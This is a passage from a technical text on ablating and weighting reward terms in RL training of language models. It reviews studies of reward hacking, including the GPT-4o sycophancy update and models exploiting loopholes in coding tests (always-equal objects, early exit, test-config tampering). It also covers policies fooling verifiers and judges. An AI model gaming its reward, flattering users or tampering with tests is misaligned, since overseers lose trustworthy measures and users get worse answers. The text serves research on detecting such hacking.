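If training always finds the best policy, raising the weight of the swept term cannot lower that term's score or raise the total from the other terms. The proof is the same as for the removal inequality, applied to two positive weights instead of a positive weight and zero. Quality can rise or fall. Here it rises from 0.60 to 0.70 and then falls to 0.40, which only the held-out measure shows.

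The experimenter also has to choose the weights carefully. A sweep over 0, 0.5 and 1 would select D, B and B, which would suggest that the citation term never helps. When two neighbouring weights produce very different behaviour, it is worth training at another weight between them. Even a fine sweep can miss a good compromise, because a weighted sum never selects a policy that falls short of a mixture of two others on the measured terms, however much the readers like it. For example, if A's correctness were 0.65 instead of 0.70, no weight would select A, and the selected policy would change directly from D to B at a weight of about 0.36.

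In GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation can cancel a term's weight. Suppose every answer in a group is correct, and half score 0.2 on citations while the other half score 0.4. The advantages are −1 and +1 whether the citation weight is 1 or 0.01. A small weight makes a term weak only in groups where the other terms also differ, so for a model that gets most questions right, lowering the weight may change little until it reaches zero.

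This may partly explain why *OpenReward* found so little effect from doubling the weight of its tool-choice term from 0.5 to 1. The two versions averaged 89.60% and 86.90% on three test sets, a difference the paper reports as statistically insignificant. Its main results give the trained model 91.33% on what appear to be the same test sets. That matches neither figure, so chance variation between runs may be at least as large as the effect of the weight.

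Singhal and colleagues tripled the weight of the KL penalty from 0.04 to 0.12. On WebGPT, this cut the average answer from 230 to 120 tokens. The reward gain was much smaller and still came mostly from length, although the share from other sources rose from 2% to 15%. On RLCD, the answers did not get shorter. These results strengthen their case against the reward model, because holding the policy closer to its starting point did not make it improve much in other ways.

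### Paying for behaviour only when the answer is right

A term's weight sets how much it contributes to the total reward. An experimenter can also change when a term counts. The most common such change is a gate, which rewards good behaviour only when the answer is correct.

*OpenReward* trained a model to pick the better of two answers. In the main design, a correct pick earned one point, and good tool choices added up to half a point, gated on the pick being correct. One arm of the ablation removed the gate and rewarded tool choices whether or not the pick was correct. The model then searched far too much in both training and evaluation, which the paper describes as reward hacking.

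Without the gate, a group of wrong picks can teach the policy that searching earns reward, just as a group of wrong answers can teach it formatting. The gate gives all of those attempts zero reward, so the policy learns nothing from them.

The experiment has two weaknesses. The paper's discussion of the ungated arm describes excessive searching but gives no accuracy figure, so it doesn't show how much the searching harmed the judgments. The ungated arm may also have differed from the main design in more than the gate. Its rewards ranged from −0.5 to 1.5, which implies that bad tool choices could lose points, whereas the tool score in the main design runs from 0 to 1.

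A gate also helps in the four-policy example. If each policy cites equally well in its right and wrong answers, and citations count only when the answer is correct, the average reward becomes correctness × (1 + w × citations). At a weight of 1, A earns 1.05, B earns 1.00, D earns 0.975 and C earns 0.605, so training selects A, the policy that the expert readers prefer. It does so for any weight between 0.40 and about 1.33, a range more than six times as wide as under the plain sum. Above 1.33, training selects B again. The gate removes citation points from wrong answers, but at a high enough weight a policy can still get the highest reward by stuffing its correct answers with sources.

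*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) rewarded brevity only in correct answers, comparing the length of each with the average for correct answers in its group. On easier problems, this made responses much shorter with little loss in performance. However, the researchers selected the checkpoint with the shortest responses among those that had lost no more than one point on a validation set, so the small loss partly reflects this selection.

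The most extensive comparison of gated and ungated rewards comes from Verma, who trained the search agent whose accuracy fell while its training score rose. Having blamed the plain sum for that collapse, Verma multiplied all four behaviour terms by a gate that depends on F1, a score between 0 and 1 for how closely the answer matches the reference:

R = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · (behaviour terms)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma gives two reasons for preferring this smooth curve to an on-off switch. The first, that partly correct answers get some credit for good searching, is sound. The second, that the reward stays differentiable, matters little because GRPO uses the reward only as a number attached to each sampled answer and never differentiates it. Three of the four behaviour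 terms are penalties, and when the answer is completely wrong the gate cancels them along with the bonus. The agent is therefore penalised no more for a completely wrong answer after twenty pointless searches than after one.

Verma compared the gated reward with three alternatives:

| Reward | What Verma reports |
|---|---|
| F1 alone | Training collapsed, with excessive tool calls; stopped at about step 600 |
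| Plain sum, no gate | Training survived, but results were worse and declined |
| Constant gate | Worst result among the changes to the reward's structure |

In the F1 arm, dropping all the behaviour terms didn't help, so they were not the whole problem. Verma's explanation is that a single term can run out of learning signal, while several different terms rarely do so at the same time. That is plausible but not firmly established. An earlier run in the same book also rewarded F1 alone, but with two modifications to GRPO, and it stopped collapsing, so the training method may have mattered as much as the reward.

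The constant gate is harder to interpret than Verma suggests. Multiplying the behaviour terms by a fixed number only changes their weights in a plain sum. If the gate was literally constant, that arm tested the ungated reward with a second set of weights, and its poor result is not evidence about when a gate should open. The result does fit Verma's broader claim that changing the weights of an ungated sum won't fix it, although two sets of weights are far too few to prove that.

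This evidence comes from one author's self-published book, and the summary of these runs gives verdicts such as "worse" rather than scores. The runs that would have isolated individual terms are also unfinished. The run without the grounding term ran out of memory at about step 618, Verma paused the run without the cost penalty at about step 250, and the run without the redundancy penalty had not begun. Verma attributes the excessive tool calls in the F1 run to the missing cost penalty, but that run lacked all four behaviour terms, and the run that could have tested this explanation is the one Verma paused.

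Verma acknowledges those gaps and describes when a gate fails. If the model almost never gets an answer right, the gate stays closed and the behaviour terms provide no training signal. Such a model first needs easier problems, partial credit or some training on worked examples.

### Replacing a term that can't be dropped

Removing or gating a reward term requires another term to train on. When the suspect term is the main one, the experimenter can replace it with a more accurate version. If the suspicious behaviour then becomes less frequent and held-out quality improves, the policy had been exploiting errors in the old version.

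*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports this experiment on models that answer medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria such as facts the answer should mention. A second language model, the verifier, checked the answer against each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it marked as met. In each subject, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and kept everything else the same.

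Three outside judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the untrained model's answers, and their majority verdict served as the reference. By that standard, the weak verifier wrongly accepted 10.3% of the medical criteria and 19.8% of the scientific ones. The strong verifier wrongly accepted about 5% of each.

Mahmoud and colleagues tracked exploitation during training. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria the verifier had just begun to accept and calculated the weighted share that all three judges rejected.

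| Verifier | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak verifier, about two-thirds of the apparent new progress was false. Most of the verifier's errors came from lax grading. It accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, gave credit for claims the answers never stated, or accepted answers that matched only the general topic. The strong verifier made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

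The rising share does not by itself show that exploitation grew, because random verifier errors could also produce it. If the verifier makes 64 random false acceptances at every check, they account for 39% of new acceptances when there are 100 genuine improvements, but 65% when learning slows and there are only 34. Random errors alone would not explain the other results, though. The weak verifier's reward kept climbing after the judges' scores had levelled off. The models were also tested on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The weakly trained model peaked there at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the strongly trained model was still improving at its last checkpoint. Each configuration had only one seed, but the medical result with the weak verifier recurred in models of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

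The replacement therefore identified a real fault, but it didn't fix the model. The three judges preferred the strongly trained medical model to the original on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% without them. On a seven-point scale, training had improved completeness by 1.07 points and worsened factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. These judges are language models too, and may share blind spots. But such judges tend to favour long answers, so their preference for the more concise original is harder to dismiss.

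The rubric itself is probably the cause. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain and only 8.6% to things it should avoid or get right, so a model can earn most of the points by mentioning more. HealthBench is a held-out measure made by different people, but it has a similar flaw, with 76.1% of its weight on things to include. The strongly trained model's rising HealthBench score is therefore weak evidence against the judges' verdict.

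Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link between the rubric's weights and the decline in quality as a correlation, and suggest reweighting the categories next, which would be a weight sweep within the rubric. If raising the weight on errors and irrelevance restored quality with the same verifier, that would be much stronger evidence that the rubric caused the decline.

A better judge can also fail in a way that is harder to notice. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, describes an experiment in which policies exploited non-reasoning judges of every size. When the researchers switched to reasoning judges, the policy's outputs also earned undeserved high scores from the more trusted judge meant to catch the problem. Those outputs won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. Anyone who looked only at the trusted judge's scores would have concluded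 that the replacement had worked.

A stricter term is also not always more accurate. In the small test with tagged answers, one arm gave credit only when the correct number appeared inside the tags. Its score nearly tripled, from 0.100 to 0.270, mostly because the model learned to use the tags. The share of responses with proper tags rose from 0.417 to 0.890, while the share of tagged responses with the right answer rose only from about 24% to 30%.

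The same thing happens at a larger scale. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) tested a model on mathematics problems before and after GRPO training. Under a strict scorer that required a particular answer format, accuracy rose from 46.19% to 77.27%. Under a scorer that accepted the final answer in other forms, it rose from 66.75% to 77.27%. About two-thirds of the 31-point gain under the strict scorer therefore came from presenting answers in the required form. An experimenter who replaces a lenient term with a strict one should score both policies both ways, to avoid mistaking better formatting for better mathematics.

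## When reward terms mask or restrain one another

Removing one reward term at a time can make a harmful term look harmless, because the policy may switch to exploiting another one. This effect is called masking. Single-term removal can also lead researchers to discard a useful term, because one that seems to do nothing may be stopping the policy from exploiting another.

### Two exploited terms

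In the four-policy example, the team rewarded only correctness and citations, and removing the citation term exposed the fault at once. Suppose the team adds a brevity term and gives all three terms a weight of 1. The table shows the reward each policy earns in four arms.

| Reward | A | B | C | D | Policy selected | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 1.70 | 1.80 | 1.65 | 1.55 | B | 0.40 |
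| Without citations | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1.55 | 1.25 | C | 0.35 |
| Without brevity | 1.20 | 1.50 | 0.65 | 1.05 | B | 0.40 |
| Without both | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.75 | D | 0.60 |

Removing both the citation and brevity terms raises quality from 0.40 to 0.60, but a leave-one-out experiment would miss this because it covers only the first three rows (and an arm without correctness, where training again selects B). From those rows, the team would conclude that the citation term helps slightly and that the brevity term makes no difference. The citation term seems to help because removing only that term moves training from the citation-stuffed policy to the terse one, which the expert readers like even less.

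When the team removes the citation term, the brevity score jumps from 0.30 to 1.00, so the obvious next arm removes both terms. Removing brevity first doesn't suggest a next arm, because training still selects the same policy with the same scores.

Masking also limits how reliably a failure can be traced to a missing reward term. Verma proposes using ablation results as a lookup table, so that excessive searching, for instance, points to a missing cost penalty. This works only if each removal produces its own recognizable failure, which Verma presents as a hypothesis. In the example, removing the brevity term produces no new failure, and removing the citation term produces a failure associated with the brevity term.

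Useful parts can hide each other's value in the same way. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021), a paper on interpreting language models, points out that if two components do the same critical job and only one is needed, leave-one-out gives both a value of zero. *ModelLens* (2026) found a milder case in a system that recommends AI models for a task. A model's name and its written description each helped considerably on its own, but added much less when the system already had the other.

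### Measuring the overlap

The four quality scores are enough to calculate how far the effect of one term depends on the other. Write M with two subscripts, the first for citations and the second for brevity, using 1 if the term is in the reward and 0 if it isn't. The interaction is

M₁₁ − M₁₀ − M₀₁ + M₀₀ = 0.40 − 0.40 − 0.35 + 0.60 = +0.25.

The arm that rewards only correctness has a quality of 0.60. Adding a citation term lowers quality by 0.20, and adding a brevity term instead lowers it by 0.25. If the two losses added up, a reward with both terms would give a quality of 0.15. The actual quality is 0.40, which is 0.25 higher, because training can select only one bad policy at a time.

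The sign of an interaction is easy to misread. *HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for explaining the effects of training settings, describes a positive interaction as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. These labels fit parts that improve the result, but when both parts do harm, a positive interaction means that the harms overlap.

An interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it, as *CONCORD-Rec* (2026) notes when it applies the same formula to a recommendation system. If a held-out test gives its lowest score to any bad answer, a second exploited term can't lower the score further, and the interaction will be positive even if readers would find the combination much worse.

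### Dividing the blame

Together, the citation and brevity terms lower quality by 0.20 compared with correctness alone, but that loss is hard to divide between them. The leave-one-out differences are +0.05 for citations and zero for brevity, which add up to a small gain instead of a loss. Adding each term separately to the correctness reward changes quality by −0.20 for citations and −0.25 for brevity, a total loss of 0.45, which is more than twice the actual loss.

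*Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (Moehle, Boyd and Ang, 2021) discusses this problem for investment strategies. One option is to add the terms in sequence and record the change at each step. The changes sum to the right total, but each term's share depends on the order. The Shapley value, a method for dividing a group's earnings among its members, averages each term's share over all possible orders.

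| Order of adding terms | Change from citations | Change from brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, then brevity | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Brevity, then citations | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.075 | −0.125 |

The two averages add up to −0.20, as they should. Correctness stays in the reward throughout because the team could not train on a reward with no terms. Moehle and colleagues favour the Shapley value because it is the only method that meets all four of these conditions. The shares and the baseline must sum to the observed result. The baseline must equal the performance with every optional part switched off. Interchangeable parts must get equal shares. A part's share must not fall if its contribution stays the same or grows in every combination.

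These are sensible rules for sharing credit, but they don't identify which term to remove. Brevity gets the larger share of the blame, even though removing it from the team's actual reward changes nothing. With only two terms, the four quality scores are more useful than the Shapley values. Shapley values become more helpful when there are too many combinations to inspect individually.

### The same two terms as guards

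Now suppose the team halves the weights on citations and brevity and leaves correctness at 1.

| Reward | A | B | C | D | Policy selected | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 1.20 | 1.15 | 1.10 | 1.15 | A | 0.70 |
| Without citations | 0.95 | 0.65 | 1.05 | 1.00 | C | 0.35 |
| Without brevity | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.90 | B | 0.40 |
| Without both | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.75 | D | 0.60 |

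Training now selects the balanced policy, which the expert readers like best. Removing the brevity term still leads to citation-stuffing, and removing the citation term still leads to terseness, because each term keeps the policy from gaining reward by exploiting the other.

Of the four quality scores, only the one for the full reward has changed. The interaction rises from +0.25 to +0.55, so it is positive both when the terms mask each other and when they restrain each other. The team has to compare the full reward with the arm that has neither term to tell the two cases apart. Removing both terms improves quality when they mask each other, but here it lowers quality from 0.70 to 0.60.

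The example also qualifies Verma's claim that changing the weights in a plain sum only moves the hack elsewhere. Setting one weight to zero does move the hack from citations to brevity, but halving both weights removes it, much as lowering the citation weight did in the earlier sweep.

### Terms that are safe to drop singly

When two reward terms prevent the same exploit, either can seem dispensable because the other still prevents it. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a household robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at one point, so they write the true reward as [1, 1, 1].

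If the designer forgets the kitchen, the proxy is [1, 1, 0]. This proxy is unhackable, meaning that it never ranks two sets of rooms in the opposite order from the true reward. A set that beats another on the proxy does so by at least one point. The missing kitchen is worth only one point, so the two sets can at worst tie on the true reward. By the same argument, forgetting only the bedroom is safe.

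Omitting both the bedroom and kitchen terms leaves [1, 0, 0], which is hackable. Cleaning only the attic earns one point and cleaning only the other two rooms earns nothing, although the owner would rather have the two rooms cleaned. A designer who removed each term separately, found no reversal either time, and then deleted both would have created this fault.

Skalse and colleagues draw a rough rule from this: omissions are safe if everything omitted matters no more in total than any single thing the reward keeps. Leave-one-out doesn't check this total. A similar problem arises when a designer keeps every term but ignores differences in value. If the rooms are worth [1, 1.5, 2], rewarding them equally causes no reversal. If they are worth [1, 1.5, 3], the equal reward favours the attic and bedroom over the kitchen alone, although the kitchen is worth more to the owner than the other two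 rooms combined.

Even the safe case offers limited protection. Suppose the robot has time to clean either the attic or the other two rooms. With the kitchen omitted, the two plans tie at one point each, and the robot may pick the worse one. The guarantee also depends on the robot either always cleaning a room or never cleaning it. A robot that cleans only the attic, and does so six days in ten, averages 0.6 points on both the proxy and the true reward. One that cleans the attic five days in ten and the kitchen every day averages only 0.5 on the proxy but 1.5 on the true reward.

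### When everything competes for the same effort

In the robot example, the designer could leave something out without making the proxy hackable. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a model in which leaving anything out eventually does harm. In this model, the designer wants more of every attribute of the world, but all the attributes draw on a limited resource, and the reward covers only some of them.

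In their first theorem, an optimizer that settles on a final state drives every attribute missing from the reward to its lowest possible value. Otherwise, it could lower a missing attribute further, use the freed resource to increase a rewarded attribute, and get more reward.

They illustrate the model with a content platform whose true objective is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. No attribute can fall below zero, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Suppose the platform starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. If the reward covers only revenue and engagement, and the optimizer shifts effort evenly, the total first rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to about 14.1 as revenue and engagement approach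 7.07 each and the other two approach zero.

An ablation that stopped at the halfway point would suggest that the platform needed no reward for diversity or well-being, because the total at that point, 20, is the best it could reach with all four terms rewarded. Those two terms restrain the policy only later, when further gains in revenue and engagement are outweighed by the losses they cause. Removing a reward term may therefore do harm that a short training run doesn't reveal.

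The second theorem gives the conditions under which true quality must eventually fall below any given level. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. For any given level of quality, the possible states that are at least that good must form a bounded set, which roughly means that pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. The optimizer must also push the proxy to its limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns in every attribute, with a few technical conditions, are enough to make the set bounded.

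These assumptions fit citations and brevity well, because the two compete directly for space in an answer. They fit less well for correctness and citation quality, which may improve together for a long time as a model gets better at research, and the theorem has little bearing on that period. The theoretical model also makes it harder to distinguish a useful term from a guard, because removing any valued attribute from the reward frees resources for the others.

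One remedy in the paper is to hold every unrewarded attribute at its starting value while the optimizer improves the rewarded ones. A guard term does this imperfectly, and only for the quantity it measures. Another remedy is to let the designer revise the reward during training. This suits the platform example, where the attributes most worth rewarding change at the halfway point.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

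A reward term that restrains another can also fail without anyone removing it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company prepares such updates by testing many adjustments separately, combining them into one model and evaluating the result. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change "had looked beneficial individually".

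One of the changes added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". This is plausible because under GRPO, for example, adding an independent term weakens the others, just as removing one strengthens them. However, OpenAI doesn't name its training algorithm or give any weights.

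OpenAI's explanation is still a hypothesis. The company calls it an "early assessment" and says that the changes "may have" contributed and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but has no evidence of a broad effect. It does not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, or with the primary signal restored to its earlier strength.

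Retraining the model with different combinations of the changes would have helped only if OpenAI had also measured sycophancy, and it had no deployment evaluation that did so. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and so did its A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new version. OpenAI uses thumbs ratings as one of the metrics in those tests, so the tests partly measured the same kind of approval that the new signal rewarded.

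Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users in the test seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers' impressions were closer to a held-out measure of sycophancy than any of the metrics were.

### What it costs to test combinations

A full factorial experiment trains one arm for every combination of terms. With k terms, it needs 2ᵏ arms, whereas leave-one-out needs k + 1. For a reward with five terms and five seeds per arm, the main options compare as follows.

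| Design | Arms | Runs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 6 | 30 | The effect of each single removal |
| Leave-one-out plus every pair | 16 | 80 | Masking between any two terms |
| Half factorial | 16 | 80 | Average effects and pairwise interactions, if larger interactions are small |
| Full factorial | 32 | 160 | Every interaction |

One arm of the full factorial has no reward terms, so it needs no training, which saves five runs. Keeping the correctness term in every arm saves more, because only four terms then vary and the full factorial shrinks to 16 arms, or 80 runs. It also keeps policies that weren't rewarded for correct answers out of the averages.

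Abdelaziz and colleagues trained six of the 32 combinations of their five tool-use reward terms. Their validity and tool-name terms both reward the model for calling a tool that exists, so each may partly compensate when the other is removed. One more training run without either term would test this with far less compute than training all 32 combinations.

Factorial designs are large but efficient, because every run contributes to the estimate for every term. With five reward terms and one seed per arm, a full factorial has 32 runs and compares 16 policies trained with a given term against 16 trained without it. A 30-run leave-one-out experiment compares five with five. Medical researchers use factorials for this reason. *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST) to optimize an HIV care continuum*, a trial protocol, estimates that testing five parts of a treatment programme requires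 512 participants in a factorial experiment and 2,560 in five separate ones. A leave-one-out experiment with groups the same size as those in the separate experiments would require 1,536, because all five comparisons share one group.

Leave-one-out measures a term's effect in the reward the team actually uses, while a factorial averages that effect over all combinations of the other terms. In the half-weight example, the average effect of citations is +0.075, which combines a gain of 0.35 when brevity is in the reward with a loss of 0.20 when it isn't. A team that ran a factorial and reported only the averages would leave out how the terms interact, which is what the extra runs were meant to show.

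Psychotherapy researchers have had a similar debate about "dismantling" studies, which remove parts of a therapy to see whether it still works. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* proposes redesigning a well-known dismantling study on depression so that it would test all eight combinations of three therapy components. The same design suits a reward with three suspect terms.

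A fractional factorial trains a chosen subset of the combinations. *Multiphase optimization of a multicomponent intervention for informal dementia caregivers*, another trial protocol, tests five components in 16 of the 32 possible conditions, chosen to estimate the separate effects and the pairwise interactions. For five reward terms, one standard choice is to keep the arms that remove an even number of terms. These are the full reward, the ten arms that remove two terms, and the five that keep only one. None of them removes a single term, so a team that also wants leave-one-out results needs five more arms.

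Running only some of the combinations causes aliasing, which means that the experiment can't separate certain effects from each other. In the 16-arm design for five terms, each pairwise interaction is mixed with an interaction among the other three terms. That is tolerable if three-way interactions are small. Wever and colleagues' study of training settings gives some support for this assumption, since separate effects and low-order interactions explained most of the improvement in performance. But three-way interactions among reward terms may not be small, because a small change in the reward can switch training to a completely different policy.

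Smaller fractions of a full factorial design alias more effects with one another. *Application of the multiphase optimization strategy to a pilot study* tested eight components of a programme against childhood obesity in 16 conditions instead of 256. The researchers accepted the aliasing because they were checking whether the programme was practical, not whether it worked. In the usual 16-arm design for eight factors, the 28 pairwise interactions fall into seven groups of four, and the interactions within a group can't be separated. If the factors were reward terms, such a design could show that masking was present but not which pair of terms was responsible.

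With many terms, a team can also estimate Shapley values by sampling. Moehle and colleagues suggest adding the parts in random orders, averaging the change each part makes, and storing results to reuse when a combination comes up again. They assume a simulator that gives a definite result for each combination. A retrained policy varies with its seed, so a reward team would have training noise as well as sampling error.

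Removing several suspect terms together takes fewer runs. In the first version of the example, with weights of 1, the team could find the damage by comparing two arms, the full reward and correctness alone, which takes ten runs with five seeds per arm. If quality improves, the team can restore the terms one at a time to see which brings the problem back. CONCORD-Rec reduces the number of runs in a similar way at a later stage, by testing a fourth factor only in the best and most informative of its eight combinations.

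Group removal and leave-one-out can each miss effects that the other reveals. At half weights, removing citations and brevity together lowers quality only from 0.70 to 0.60, which gives little sign that removing either one alone would lower it to 0.40 or less. A team that can run only a few arms should therefore include both kinds of removal before declaring any term harmless.

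## Whether the behaviour disappears when the term does

A team may discover an exploited reward term halfway through an expensive training run. The cheapest response is to set the term's weight to zero and continue from the current checkpoint. This tests whether the behaviour continues after the term is removed. In the experiments described so far, every arm began from the original model, so they tested whether the behaviour arises without the term in the first place.

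In the four-policy example, both experiments would give the same result, because training always selected the policy with the highest reward, regardless of earlier training. Real training adjusts an existing policy. Under GRPO, a policy reliably loses a habit only if some of its answers lack the habit and earn more reward. A habit can therefore survive if it doesn't lower the reward from the remaining terms, or if it does but nearly every answer has it. If only 1% of answers lack the habit and each group has eight answers, about 92% of groups contain no alternative for training to reinforce.

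### Three arms instead of two

Telling these effects apart requires three arms with the same starting model, prompts and total number of steps. The first arm keeps the term throughout, the second never has it, and the third continues from the first arm's midway checkpoint without it. Suppose the final share of answers padded with irrelevant sources is 60% in the first arm, 5% in the second and 20% in the third.

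| Comparison | Difference | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout minus never | 55 points | The effect of having the term at all |
| Throughout minus removed midway | 40 points | The effect of keeping it for the second half |
| Removed midway minus never | 15 points | The residue of the first half |

The residue and the effect of the second half add up to the total effect. If the removed-midway arm had also ended at 60%, the term would have been needed to start the padding but not to maintain it. If all three arms had ended at 60%, the padding would have had some other cause.

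The remaining behaviour may still be declining when training ends, since the arm that loses the term midway trains without it for only half as many steps as the arm that never had it. The experimenter should therefore measure the behaviour at several checkpoints after the removal. If the reward includes a KL penalty, the experimenter should compute it relative to the original model in every arm. A penalty relative to the midway checkpoint would discourage the policy from losing the behaviour it learned before the removal.

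### The citation reward in DR Tulu

*DR Tulu*, the paper on the report-writing model described earlier, ran two of these three arms. It trained the model with the citation reward until step 650, then continued to step 1,300 in two runs, one with the reward and one without, keeping all other settings the same.

| Benchmark | With citation reward | Without it after step 650 |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 42.7 | 44.7 |
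| ResearchQA | 71.0 | 71.9 |
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 86.4 | 86.7 |
| DeepResearchBench | 42.1 | 41.4 |
| Average | 60.6 | 61.2 |

The gap of 0.6 points is about as large as the effect of a trivial change in testing, since giving the finished model a different web browser moved its average by 0.5 points. The result supports the claim that the model didn't need the citation reward after step 650, which is when the main training run stopped using it.

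The comparison doesn't show that the citation reward never mattered, because both branches had already trained on it for 650 steps. The reward might have taught the model to cite well, after which the habit persisted or the other rewards maintained it, or it might never have had any effect. The two branches would score alike in either case. The appendix of *DR Tulu* limits its conclusion to "this regime", but the main text drops the qualification and credits the gains to the rubric reward rather than the auxiliary ones. Clear benchmark gains were only starting to appear at step 650, which supports the main text's claim, but early practice at citing could still have contributed to the later gains.

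An arm trained without the citation reward from the start would settle the question. It would have added 1,300 steps to the 1,950 taken by the shared run and its two branches. The researchers say that testing every combination of auxiliary rewards was beyond their budget, but this arm would have required only one extra run.

Citation scores for each branch would also have helped. Citation precision on ScholarQA-CS2 rose from 65.3 to 90.5 and recall from 51.6 to 71.6 between the start of reinforcement learning and the final model, but the ablation reports only overall scores. The designers also knew that the model could exploit the reward by copying retrieved text word for word to raise its citation precision, and their system can write new grading criteria against such copying during training. Counting copied passages in both branches would have shown whether the model copied less once citations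 stopped earning reward.

### Hacking that stopped and came back

The citation term may have been useful. The most detailed evidence on an exploited term comes from *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, in which Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained language models on programming problems. The reward was the share of tests a program passed in an incomplete test suite with three loopholes. A program could return an object that compares as equal to any expected answer, exit early, or tamper with the test framework's configuration file. The researchers used a complete test suite as the held-out measure and counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete suite and below 0.1 on the complete one.

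The researchers trained seven open models from three families and used one of them, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, for the experiments that changed the reward partway through training. Besides counting hacks, they measured what they call PRIME, the model's ability to recognize and explain the gap between the reward and the real task. They showed each checkpoint a fixed set of hacks and asked whether each program solved the problem, whether a limited test suite would accept it, and what loophole would explain the difference. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of hacks on which all three answers earned at least 4. The score passed 0.35 at about step 124, about 40 steps before hacking reached a sustained rate of 25%.

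At about step 180, with the hack rate at 40% and the PRIME score at 0.74, Beigi and colleagues copied the checkpoint and continued training under several different rewards. In three branches, they closed two loopholes and left one open. They call these branches "leave-one-out", but the "one" is the loophole left open. Within 60 steps, 49% to 61% of programs exploited the open loophole, depending on which one it was. The model's explanations of that loophole improved 12 to 17 steps before its use increased. Anyone tracking only the two closed loopholes would have seen those exploits fade and missed that hacking as a whole was becoming more common. This resembles masking between reward terms, but it happens over time in a single policy.

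In another branch, the researchers replaced the faulty tests with the complete suite. Hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, and honest solutions recovered, but the PRIME score stayed at around 0.73. When the researchers restored the faulty tests after 80 steps, hacking returned to a sustained 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps for the original model. If the ablation had ended before the faulty tests were restored, it would have appeared to fix the hacking.

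If hacking vanishes after a team removes a term, the team can claim that the policy no longer hacks under the current reward, but not that it would be as slow to hack as a fresh model if a later training stage had a similar flaw. Briefly training a copy of the policy with the term restored would test this. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, hacking returned after only 22 steps.

The comparison between 22 and 164 steps probably overstates the residue. By the time the faulty tests returned, the policy had trained on programming for about 260 steps, while the original model had no such training. A fairer control would train a model on the complete tests for 260 steps, then on the faulty ones. If that model also began hacking within 22 steps, the policy's quick relapse would reflect general programming skill rather than an effect of earlier hacking. The experiment has no such control because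 every branch started from the checkpoint at step 180.

The steady PRIME score is even weaker evidence. The questions mention a limited test suite and ask for the loophole, so they measure whether the model can explain an exploit, not whether it tends to use one. In a comparison of model families, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B had the highest PRIME score, 0.82, but hacked less often than the other instruction-tuned models.

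One branch, trained on random rewards, did lose the ability. Its PRIME score fell to about 0.15 in 70 steps. Beigi and colleagues conclude that the ability persists under any coherent reward and decays only under an incoherent one. But training on random rewards may have damaged the model more generally. A coding test at the end of that branch would help distinguish the two explanations.

There is better evidence that the ability contributes to hacking. When the researchers suppressed the internal activity patterns associated with it, hacking fell by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. However, ordinary failures increased, and the researchers don't present suppression as a clean remedy. They also acknowledge studying only programming tasks with known loopholes.

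### Other relapses and shifts

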